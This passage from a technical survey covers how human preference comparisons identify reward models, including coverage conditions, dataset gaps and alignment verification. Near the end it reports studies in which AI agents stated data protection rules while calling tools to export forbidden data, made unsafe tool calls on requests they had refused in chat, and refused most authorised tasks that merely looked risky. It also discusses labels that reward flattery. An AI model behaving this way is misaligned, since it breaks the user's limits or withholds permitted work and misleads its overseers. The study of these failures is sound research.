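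The theorem assumes labels without errors. If errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and comparisons were repeated endlessly, the two developers would make errors at different rates, and the proof would fail. Whitfill and Slocum therefore argue separately that error rates are a bad measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both corrections the same weight. This argument is persuasive because an error rate reflects how easily people notice a difference, and people can easily notice a trivial one.

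They also point out that real datasets usually contain a single comparison of each pair, so there is no rate to observe. Kaufmann and colleagues are more optimistic, because a smooth network has to fit many related pairs at once, which gives it some information about strength of preference. In their simulations, the gaps learned from ordinary choices correlated with the true gaps, though less closely than those learned with additional signals.

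Whitfill and Slocum propose a remedy from economics. They asked five labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took about 6–10% longer than plain comparisons, and trained models to match the amounts. They also prove that the method always selects the best model if there is unlimited data of this kind and value is proportional to money.

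In a first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum had labellers choose between pairs of models that differed on only three requests, so that a person could judge each model as a whole. A version of DPO trained on the labellers' stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the scores were 92% and 33%. In full training on real data, both methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting the cases by the amounts put the new method ahead by 56.7% to 52.8%, though ordinary DPO did better on matters of style. So the amounts did not make the model better overall at telling good answers from bad, but they shifted its accuracy towards the cases people cared about more. The labellers never paid, however, and the amounts they stated may differ from what they would really pay.

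An easier way to measure preference strength is to use the ratings that many annotators already give, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these ratings as ordered categories and fits the reward model to them. The resulting models predict the rating of new comparisons to within one level about 85% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum object that such scales have no fixed unit, so five small improvements need not add up to one large one. They are right about a single rating, but ranking the gaps between answers gives more information than ranking the answers themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of gaps determines the reward up to its scale and zero point.

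Recording response times requires no extra questions. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up randomly around a steady drift v, the difference in value between the options, until it reaches a threshold b for one option or −b for the other. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the choices alone, without the times, follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

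Response times add the most information when choices are nearly unanimous. With a threshold of 1, two people facing drifts of 5 and 10 will both pick the better option more than 99.99% of the time, but the second will decide twice as fast on average. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times help most when preferences are strong. Echenique and colleagues prove that response times can also be used to recover the average preference of labellers who differ, if they all share the same threshold.

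Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, and Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulations and on choices between sums of money at different dates. Response times also vary with the annotator's general speed and the complexity of the task. Kaufmann and colleagues address this by comparing times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own decisions, and in simulations they matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. But people spot the spelling mistake at once, so a fast decision is still no better evidence of importance than a unanimous one. Asking people about money avoids this problem because the question is directly about importance.

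*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the policy only on the ranking of rewards, on the grounds that their sizes are unreliable. This prevents sizes that the data never determined from affecting the policy. However, the method cannot weigh the medical error against the two matters of style, because that requires the sizes.

Richer labels can also create new ambiguities. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets labellers mark two options as incomparable when each is better on a different objective, such as speed and safety. Under its extension of the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited, sufficiently varied labels determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the labels do not determine which objective is which, or how sharply the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same labels.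 This does not matter to a developer who wants to maximise the total, but one who wants to guarantee a minimum level of safety cannot tell which part of the learned reward is safety.

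## When a finite set of comparisons is rich enough

The results so far concern data that includes every comparison people could make, each repeated without limit. A real dataset contains a finite selection of comparisons, and whether it is rich enough depends more on how the two answers in each pair differ than on the size of the dataset.

### The rank condition

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = θ·φ, where φ lists the features of an answer and θ gives each feature's weight. The probability of a label then depends only on θ·z, where z is the difference between the two answers' features. If some nonzero vector v satisfies v·z = 0 for every pair in the dataset, then θ and θ + v give every label the same probability, and collecting more labels on the same pairs cannot distinguish them. The labels can therefore determine θ only if no such v exists, which means that the difference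 vectors must span the feature space.

Persistent excitation adds a minimum strength to this requirement. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, call a signal w persistently exciting if there are a window length and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length,

sum of wwᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. This means that the squares of the signal's components in any one direction add up to at least α. For comparisons, z takes the place of w and the sum runs over the whole dataset. There is no need for a moving window, because people judge each pair separately and the order of the pairs doesn't matter.

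Borghesi and colleagues distinguish this property from the richness of the inputs, because an input that is rich enough for one system may not be for another. The distinction matters for feedback too, because a developer can collect millions of varied requests and answers while the differences between the paired answers hardly vary. If half the requests come with two short answers and the other half with two long ones, the dataset contains answers of many lengths, but the labels don't show whether people prefer short answers or long ones.

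Some directions can remain undetermined without harm. For example, the weight of a feature that records only the topic of the request just adds to the free constant for each request. The feature differences only have to span the directions in which answers to the same request can differ and that matter for the intended use.

### An example with three features

Suppose the features are accuracy, length, and agreement with the user's opinion. A dataset contains three kinds of pairs of answers. In two, the more accurate answer is also longer by the same amount. In the third, the answers differ only in how much they agree with the user. The table shows how much higher the first answer scores than the second under two candidate weightings, and includes a comparison that the dataset lacks.

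| Difference (accuracy, length, agreement) | Lead if θ = (1, 0, 1) | Lead if θ′ = (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0), not in the dataset | 1 | −1 |

Under θ people value accuracy and are indifferent to length, while under θ′ they value length and are indifferent to accuracy. Both weightings predict the same choices for every pair in the dataset (73%, 88% and 73% for the first answer), so they fit the data equally well. The vector (2, 2, 0) doesn't help distinguish them because it points in the same direction as (1, 1, 0). But when a short accurate answer is compared with a long inaccurate one, θ predicts that the short accurate answer wins 73% of the time, and θ′ predicts 27%.

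Adding this comparison restores full rank. A single label would not be enough, since even under θ it favours the long inaccurate answer 27% of the time. If the comparison is repeated 21 times, the majority of labels favour that answer only about 1% of the time.

### Items without shared features

If the answers share no features, each has a separate score. The comparisons then form a graph in which each answer is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. The labels determine all the gaps in score exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that one can get from any point to any other along the lines. If people compare only A with B and C with D, adding ten to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction, so the labels don't determine the gap between A and C. Connecting n answers takes at least n − 1 comparisons.

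When answers share features, a learner can infer some comparisons that are missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three answers with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the data include only the first two. If the labels show that the second answer scores one point higher than the first, the third must score one point higher than the second, because the features change by the same amount at each step. A learner can therefore infer that the third answer is the best, even though it was never compared with another answer.

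Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 answers, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers, whose features spanned all 16 dimensions, and excluded the best answer. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model made the best answer more likely during training. They then removed the shared features, using 500 answers and comparisons among half of them. DPO again moved probability to answers outside the comparisons, but the comparisons no longer provided any information about which of those answers were good. A developer who saw only that the model was giving new kinds of answers could not tell the two cases apart.

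### How many comparisons a complete reward function needs

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, work out how many comparisons are needed to learn a whole reward function when each reward must be learned separately. They consider tasks with S states, A actions and H stages, where each state-action pair has its own reward at each stage, between 0 and Rmax. The labeller compares complete runs by their total reward. The learner can construct any runs, including two that differ in a single state-action pair.

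They call a set of queries sufficient if the reward functions that fit the answers to those queries are exactly those that would fit the answers to all possible queries. A sufficient set thus shrinks the consistent set as far as any comparisons could. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any query would make it insufficient.

With error-free labels, a learner that must choose all its queries in advance may need HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them, one for each possible comparison between two state-action pairs at each stage. Only a direct comparison can reveal which of two neighbours in the true order is better, and the learner does not know in advance which pairs are neighbours. A learner that chooses each query after seeing the previous answers can skip many of these comparisons. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, it need not compare X with Z. This amounts to sorting a list at each stage, which takes on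 the order of HSA log₂(SA) queries in total.

If the labeller could state the exact probability of preferring one run to another, H(SA − 1) queries would be enough. Each probability gives the exact gap between two rewards, so at each stage the learner needs only enough comparisons to connect the graph. The numbers for 100 state-action pairs and one stage are as follows.

| What the labeller provides | When the learner chooses the queries | Comparisons |
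|---|---|---|
| Error-free choices | All in advance | 4,950 |
| Error-free choices | One at a time | Of the order of 660 |
| Exact preference probabilities | All in advance | 99 |

(The 660 is an order of magnitude. The strict minimum for sorting 100 items is at least 525, because there are 100! possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain.)

Drago and colleagues prove that removing a single query from a minimal sufficient set can leave a learner with the largest possible error, Rmax, in its reward function, even when every label is correct. Suppose the missing query compares X and Y, which are neighbours in the true order. The remaining answers fit a reward function that gives X almost the maximum and Y almost nothing, and they fit one that does the reverse equally well. A learner that picks the wrong one is off by nearly the whole reward scale.

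This is a worst case, since neighbours in the order may be almost equally good, and then confusing them does almost no harm. But error-free labels don't show how much better one option is than another, so the learner cannot determine whether the query it skipped was trivial or the most important one. Shared features reduce the danger, because other comparisons can then reveal how X and Y relate.

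Real labels are neither error-free nor exact probabilities. The learner has to estimate each probability by repeating the query, and the errors add up along a chain of comparisons. Drago and colleagues' bound on the cost depends mainly on the most lopsided query in the chain. If p is the probability of preferring one run, the bound grows with the inverse square of p(1 − p). A lead of five points, where people pick the better run 99.3% of the time, makes the bound nearly 900 times as large as a lead of one point. The cheapest chain therefore compares each option with its nearest neighbour in the order, which the learner must first discover. (How to choose queries well is the subject of optimal experiment design, to which a later section turns.)

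The bounds are very conservative. In simulations with nine state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, Drago and colleagues allowed an error of up to 7.5, more than the entire reward range. The recovered rewards still led to policies with an average value of 3.572, compared with 3.576 for the best possible policies.

They also acknowledge that learning a good policy generally takes fewer queries than learning a complete reward function, because the reward estimate then has to be accurate only for the states and actions that the policy visits. A complete reward function, however, remains usable when the environment changes. Most developers of language models have a less demanding goal.

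### Testing a finished system

Checking an existing system can take very few questions, because the tester does not have to learn its reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare the task to a driving test, where a short list of well-chosen situations can show whether any candidate should pass.

In the basic version, the tester has a reward function with known weights w. The robot acts optimally for its own weights w′ on the same features. It counts as aligned if every policy that is optimal under w′ is also optimal under w. For each state, the tester takes an action a that is optimal under w and an action b that is not, and calculates the features that the robot would accumulate after each, Φ(a) and Φ(b). Brown and colleagues prove that the robot is aligned if

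w′·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for all such pairs of actions. In a finite environment this is a finite list of inequalities, and many of them are usually redundant. The inequalities must be strict, because a robot whose weights are all zero would satisfy "at least zero" everywhere and yet might do anything.

Verification takes fewer comparisons than identification because w′ can lie anywhere in the right region. In the three-feature example, a tester might want a model to prefer short accurate answers to long inaccurate ones. That preference is the single inequality θ₁ > θ₂, and one error-free comparison settles it for infinitely many weightings.

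The tester doesn't need to see w′ either. They can ask the robot for its reward in enough states and solve linear equations for w′, which takes at most k states when there are k features. Preferences between trajectories can be enough too. In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot on an island earns 50 for reaching its goal, loses 1 for each step on land and loses 50 for each step in water. The tester can determine whether any robot of the assumed kind is aligned by asking two questions: whether it would rather go to the goal than wander over more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

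People can rarely write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from answers to preference questions in a driving simulator. When a simulated person answered the questions, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly. One of these tests used only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was right 72% of the time. The drop suggests that real preferences fit the assumptions much less well than simulated ones, although a single pilot is weak evidence.

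Brown and colleagues prove that observing the robot in only two specially built environments is enough to verify that it is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward function. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

All these tests assume that the robot acts rationally for some reward function, which lets the tester predict its behaviour elsewhere from a few answers. Except for the result about two environments, the proofs also require the reward to be linear in features that the tester knows. If the robot's reward includes a feature that the test leaves out, the robot can pass and still misbehave. Watching what the robot does gives weaker evidence than asking about its preferences. A robot that chooses at random, as language models do, may act well in a given state during the test and badly in the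 same state later, so a finite number of observed actions cannot prove exact alignment.

### From rank to coverage

Full rank does not guarantee precise estimates, as the earlier example of two nearly equal inputs showed. Suppose the comparison added in the three-feature example had been (1, 0.9, 0) instead of (1, −1, 0). The rank would still be full, because accuracy and length would no longer vary exactly together. But estimating the difference between their weights with the same precision would take roughly 500 times as many comparisons.

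The smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices zzᵀ measures this weakness. It is the largest α for which the excitation inequality holds, and it shows how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. The eigenvalue is 1 with (1, −1, 0) and about 0.004 with (1, 0.9, 0).

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, define uniform coverage as a lower bound on this eigenvalue (for the average instead of the sum). They show that coverage also affects how much damage bad labels can do. If an attacker can tamper with a fraction ε of the data, their upper bound on the error is roughly proportional to ε under uniform coverage, but to √ε under a weaker form of coverage. If 1% of the data are corrupt, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. Because these are upper bounds, the actual difference in error may be smaller.

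Eigenvalues require a list of features. A more general measure compares probabilities. If μ is the policy that produced the answers in the data and π is a policy of interest, the coverage coefficient C is the largest value of

π(answer) / μ(answer)

over all requests and answers. It limits how much an error that looks small in the data can grow when the new policy is in use. Suppose that an answer makes up 0.1% of the data and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. If everything else is correct, the average squared error is only 0.1. A policy that gives this answer half the time has a coefficient of at least 500, and its average squared error is 50.

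Song and colleagues use this coefficient to distinguish DPO from RLHF. Global coverage means that the same limit C applies to every possible policy. One possible policy always gives the rarest answer, so the data distribution must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. They prove that DPO has no guarantee about its result without global coverage, and that global coverage is enough to provide one.

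To see how DPO can fail, suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives D, the comparisons show that A's reward is one point higher than B's, and τ is 1. DPO learns only that A should be 2.7 times as likely as B. A policy with 73% A and 27% B fits this, and so does one with 7.3% A, 2.7% B and 90% D. Song and colleagues' proof makes a stronger assumption, that the rewards DPO implies for A and B are almost exactly right, including their level. Even then, an error of 0.01 in these rewards can leave about 1% of the probability for D. Since the reference policy never gives D, any probability on D makes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy infinite.

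Song and colleagues prove that partial coverage suffices for RLHF with a separate reward model, meaning that the coefficient needs to be reasonable only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. RLHF calculates its penalty on fresh answers from the current policy, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy begins to give D. If the learned rewards also stay between −R and R, the final divergence is at most 2R/τ. Such methods count as "online" because they use these fresh answers, although they use no new human labels. The labels contain no more information about D than they did for DPO, so RLHF avoids D only because the reference policy does.

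Strictly speaking, global coverage always holds for a language model, because the model gives every possible reply some tiny probability. But there are 10⁴⁷ possible replies of ten word fragments, so C is at least 10⁴⁷ and the theorem's guarantee for DPO is worthless. Song and colleagues point out that partial coverage can be weak too, because the divergence can be small even when the ratio is huge. For example, if the reference policy gives an answer once in a million times and the new policy gives it 10% of the time, the ratio is 100,000 but the divergence is only about 1.

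Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the missing penalty to DPO. Their hybrid method trains on the same comparisons, but also samples unlabelled answers from the current policy to measure how far it has moved from the reference policy. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise online posts, the hybrid's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. The hybrid still did worse than full RLHF, so coverage is probably not the whole explanation.

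Later work has weakened the coverage requirement further. Song and colleagues conjectured that ordinary RLHF would fail if the data covered only the optimal policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this much coverage is enough when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They point out that the exact solution of the RLHF objective changes the reference policy's probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). The objective therefore guarantees some coverage if the compared answers came from the reference policy. Coming within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Earlier work had reached the same order with deliberately pessimistic reward estimates, which Wu and colleagues show are unnecessary. Without the KL penalty, the classical lower bound is on the order of 1/ε².

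This is more useful when τ is larger. At τ = 1 the factor is 2.7, and the policy stays close to the answers that people judged. At τ = 0.1 the factor is 22,000, so an answer too rare to appear in a typical dataset could become common.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient for one-step decisions with this penalty, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the assumption to tasks with many steps. Intuitively, coverage is necessary because no method can learn to favour an answer from data that contain nothing about it. But a developer does not know the optimal policy in advance, and so cannot directly check whether a dataset covers it.

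### What survives for neural reward models

The rank condition applies to a neural reward model only if developers freeze every layer except the last, so that the reward is linear in fixed features. With GPT-3's 12,288 features, full rank requires at least 12,288 comparisons, which is not many by current standards.

Precise estimates in every direction are harder to get, because the differences z can't be large in all directions at once. The eigenvalues of the average of zzᵀ add up to the average squared length of z. If that sum is 1, at most 100 perpendicular directions can have an eigenvalue of 0.01 or more, and the smallest of the 12,288 eigenvalues can be at most about 0.00008. Collecting more comparisons still improves the estimates in every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue.

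Developers usually train the other layers too, so the features depend on the data and the model class has no small fixed dimension. A network flexible enough to score each reply separately would need a connected graph of comparisons, which means about 10⁴⁷ comparisons for a single request with replies of ten fragments. Real networks generalise from one reply to another, so the number of comparisons they need is between these extremes, but no rank condition determines it.

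Results from control theory give reason for caution here. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (López-Montero, 2026) studies systems whose state is a function, such as the temperature at every point of a heated rod. For a controllable linear system with N state variables, an input that is persistently exciting of order N + 1 guarantees informative data, meaning that the recorded inputs and states together span every direction. For infinite-dimensional systems, an input must be persistently exciting of every finite order to work for every controllable system, and even this does not guarantee informative data.

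López-Montero's counterexample is an input that passes the excitation test at every order, yet always equals a fixed linear function of the state. The record therefore looks as if a feedback controller had produced it, and it has the same defect as the earlier data from the controller u = −x. In finite dimensions, a standard theorem of linear algebra rules this out. López-Montero restores the guarantee by assuming that the system belongs to a class that includes heat flow, and by using richer inputs, with infinitely many frequencies within a limited range.

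The counterexample does not apply to reward models, because it depends on a state that evolves over time in response to the input, whereas a reward model only scores answers. Neural networks also have a finite number of parameters, however large. But the reason for caution still applies, because counting independent inputs can show that a dataset is rich enough only when the size of the model class is known. Otherwise, any guarantee has to rest on assumptions about how the unknown function behaves.

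The behaviour of the eigenvalues carries over more directly. In infinite dimensions their sum is finite, so they must approach zero, and no positive α works for all directions. In numerical experiments, López-Montero therefore counts only the "resolved directions", whose eigenvalues exceed one ten-billionth of the largest, and draws conclusions only about those. A trained reward model could be checked in the same way, by testing whether the difference between two new answers lies mostly in directions that the training comparisons resolved. If it does not, the predicted preference comes mainly from something else, such as pretraining. The check would be only as reliable as the learned features, because if the network has never learned to tell an accurate answer from a merely confident one, the difference will not appear in its features.

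Coverage coefficients apply more readily to neural networks, because they compare the probabilities of answers and do not depend on how the network represents them. Song and colleagues' bound requires only that the reward model's average error be small on answers like those in the data, which developers can partly check with comparisons they kept out of training. The loss from using the learned reward is then at most about the coverage coefficient times that error. With a typical error of 0.1 points, this limit is about 0.3 points if the coefficient is 3, but 2,200 points if it is 22,000, which is too large to be informative.

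## Which regions of behaviour feedback datasets leave open

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model has to generalise from sparse comparisons to answers that were not compared, requests that were not sampled, and users who were not annotators. Public datasets show fairly well where the gaps in coverage are. The data behind the best-known commercial models may have different gaps, but outsiders can hardly check because companies keep this part of their work closed, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

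### What the datasets contain

Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), released in 2022, is one of the oldest general datasets and still among the most used. Crowdworkers either asked a model for help or tried to provoke harmful replies, then chose between two answers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and counted more than 200 models trained on it. The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data and often deals with cooking, history or holidays. Typical topics in the harmless part are digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

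GPT-4, rather than human annotators, judged the answers in UltraFeedback (2023). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, consider this an improvement on cheap human labels, but add that the data can then be no better than GPT-4's judgement and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. According to figures in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of the roughly 796,000 comparisons (43%) in RLHFlow, a mixture of eight public datasets. A reward model trained on RLHFlow therefore learns in large part from GPT-4's preferences rather than human ones.

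Later datasets cover more languages and more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Preference at Nvidia. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from competing models, has released a set of about 140,000 votes. *mR3* (2025) reports the languages in that set. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) generated comparisons from a survey of people's values.

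| Dataset | Comparisons | Languages | Who chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 | English | 115 people |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 340,025 in RLHFlow | English | GPT-4 |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 99% English | 1,500 people |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | Five, 66% not English | 3,603 people in five countries |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | English and 13 others | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
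| Arena 140K (2025) | About 140,000 | 126, 52% English | Visitors to the site |
| PLURAL (2026) | About 500,000 | English | Language models, from 2,000 people's survey answers |

The conversations are short. In Community Alignment they run for two to four turns. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the text before the judged answer averages 3.5 turns and about 2,600 characters, and Wang and colleagues capped it at 2,000 words.

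### Requests and languages that few people sampled

A feedback dataset can include many languages but have little data for most of them. In the Arena set, English, Polish, Russian and Chinese account for 74% of the votes, and the other 122 languages average about 300 comparisons each. HelpSteer3-Preference has roughly 170 comparisons in Indonesian to represent everything an Indonesian speaker might ask.

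English data could fill the gap if people wanted the same things in every language and the model behaved the same way in other languages as in English. There is some evidence against the second condition. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models gave almost exclusively secular and individualistic answers in English, but some of them shifted towards traditional answers in Hindi. English comparisons do not reveal such changes.

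The people who give feedback are also a narrow sample. PRISM has participants from 75 countries, but more than 40% of them come from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Agarwal and colleagues. PLURAL is an attempt to cover the rest of the world without hiring annotators everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a survey with nationally representative samples from 92. A language model then used each person's answers on topics such as family, work and leisure to write everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that does not.

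They then trained separate models for five countries. This reduced the distance between a model's answers and the target country's cultural profile by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the resulting answers more typical of their countries. But the survey respondents never saw the replies they supposedly prefer. A language model inferred their preferences from their interview answers, so the new comparisons depend on how that model translates survey answers into advice. The comparisons are also all in English, so they don't narrow the gap between languages.

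### Answers that models rarely give

People can only judge the answers that the sampled models tend to write. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious answer, people rarely get to choose it, and the data don't show who would have preferred it.

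To measure how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person chose among answers to everyday requests, which language models had generated and the researchers had curated to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 models did not vary in the same way, and their English answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Only 15% of four-answer sets sampled in the usual way included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first.

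Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. A model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways, and the differences in wording add variation along many directions unrelated to religion.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could recover preferences from such data. They took the requests in PRISM and had an AI judge label the answers as a person with, for example, strongly traditional values would, which made the labels highly consistent. The fine-tuned models gave more traditional answers than the original only about as often as chance would predict, and using PRISM's own answers from 21 different models did not change this. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". When the same judge labelled these answers, the fine-tuned models moved in the desired direction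 in about 70–90% of comparisons.

This is a very clean demonstration of missing excitation, because the requests and the judge stayed the same and only the differences between the answers changed. But the same judge also graded the results, and its accuracy on hand-labelled examples was 86% for one value dimension and 78% for the other. Real people's preferences would also be noisier than the judge's.

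HH-RLHF has a gap of this kind in its harmlessness data, where a gap is least desirable. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of two. Only 11.8% were refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful, which is what a developer would want. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The other 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

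The annotators had to choose one of the two answers, so they did nothing wrong. But choosing the less harmful of two harmful answers gives no information about good refusals, and choosing nonsense over a harmful answer rewards nonsense. A reward model trained on these pairs has to extrapolate to the answers that developers want.

### Qualities that vary together

Real data also contains patterns like the one in the earlier example, where accurate answers were always longer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for them. The method converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small network to express each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The result resembles the difference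 vectors z of the rank condition, in a form that people can read.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from the preferences annotators express by their choices. Finding those differences requires no labels, so a developer can examine them before paying annotators. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. Yet the paired answers in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, while those in Community Alignment differ in content but have a fairly uniform style because one model was asked for diverse values.

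The method's features achieve about 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they don't capture a good part of what predicts people's choices. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code.

When a user makes a true claim, the accurate answer also agrees with the user, so a label favouring that answer could reward either accuracy or agreement. Only false or doubtful claims separate the two. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in nearly 42,000 examples from three datasets for how far they endorsed the user's claim, and recorded whether the claim deserved endorsement. They report the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

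| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Both answers equally agreeable | 39.6% of pairs | 51.8% | 69.8% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally favour flattery. But they warn that a dataset full of valid claims can teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even though every annotator had a good reason for their choice. In about 70% of the pairs from Community Alignment, the two answers endorsed the user's claim to the same degree, so these pairs provide no evidence about how much agreement people want.

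(The figure of 23.4% for Chatbot Arena is a different problem. There the data do separate the two qualities, and voters preferred the agreeable answer anyway.)

Features of the request can also correlate with the right response. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model, and "American" and "young" in the helpful part. A word in the request cannot by itself favour either answer, but it can change how highly a refusal is rated. If most requests that mention Muslims are hostile, the labels barely distinguish "refuse hostile requests" from "refuse requests that mention Muslims". When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the dataset, the models refused harmless questions at different rates for different groups.

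Mixing datasets does not necessarily help. Movva and colleagues estimate that in Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. A developer who combines the two gets conflicting labels for the same behaviour, and the outcome depends on the proportion of each dataset.

### Long tasks with tools

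People increasingly use language models as agents, which search files, run programs or send messages by issuing tool calls. The datasets described above consist of conversations in which people compare texts. The network processes tool calls as sequences of word fragments, as it does text, so it could apply what it learned about text to them. But comparisons of text put almost no probability on tool calls, so guarantees based on coverage are of no use for them.

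Longer tasks make this worse. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a situation unlike any in the data, 64% of runs will reach such a situation at least once within 50 steps, and the agent's later steps start from there.

Several studies have found that good behaviour in conversation does not reliably carry over to tool use. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a leading model's response to a manipulative request for pharmaceutical data. The model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same response it called the functions that retrieve and export the forbidden data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models' behaviour on identical prompts with and without executable tools. Violations rose substantially when tools were available, even on prompts that the models had refused in every text-only test.

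*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. This suggests that the models learned to refuse in chat and that this learning carried over only partly to tool calls. But artificially restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so something else must contribute.

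The results show that good scores in chat cannot be taken as evidence of safety with tools. They do not prove that missing comparisons caused the failures, because the developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, which may well include agentic tasks.

Not all agents are reckless. *AgentBoundary* (2026) builds four versions of the same task by varying whether it looks risky or routine and whether it is authorised. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the actions that looked routine but were unauthorised, and completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were authorised. A model that is simply reluctant to act would show the same pattern, and would score nearly full marks on a test made up only of unauthorised tasks. The four versions separate appearance from permission, just as a short accurate answer separates accuracy from length. Comparisons built this way would be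 useful for training as well as testing.

### Rare requests with grave consequences

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would then give about 100 dangerous answers daily. If testers draw n requests at random, the probability that they see no failure at all is

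(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

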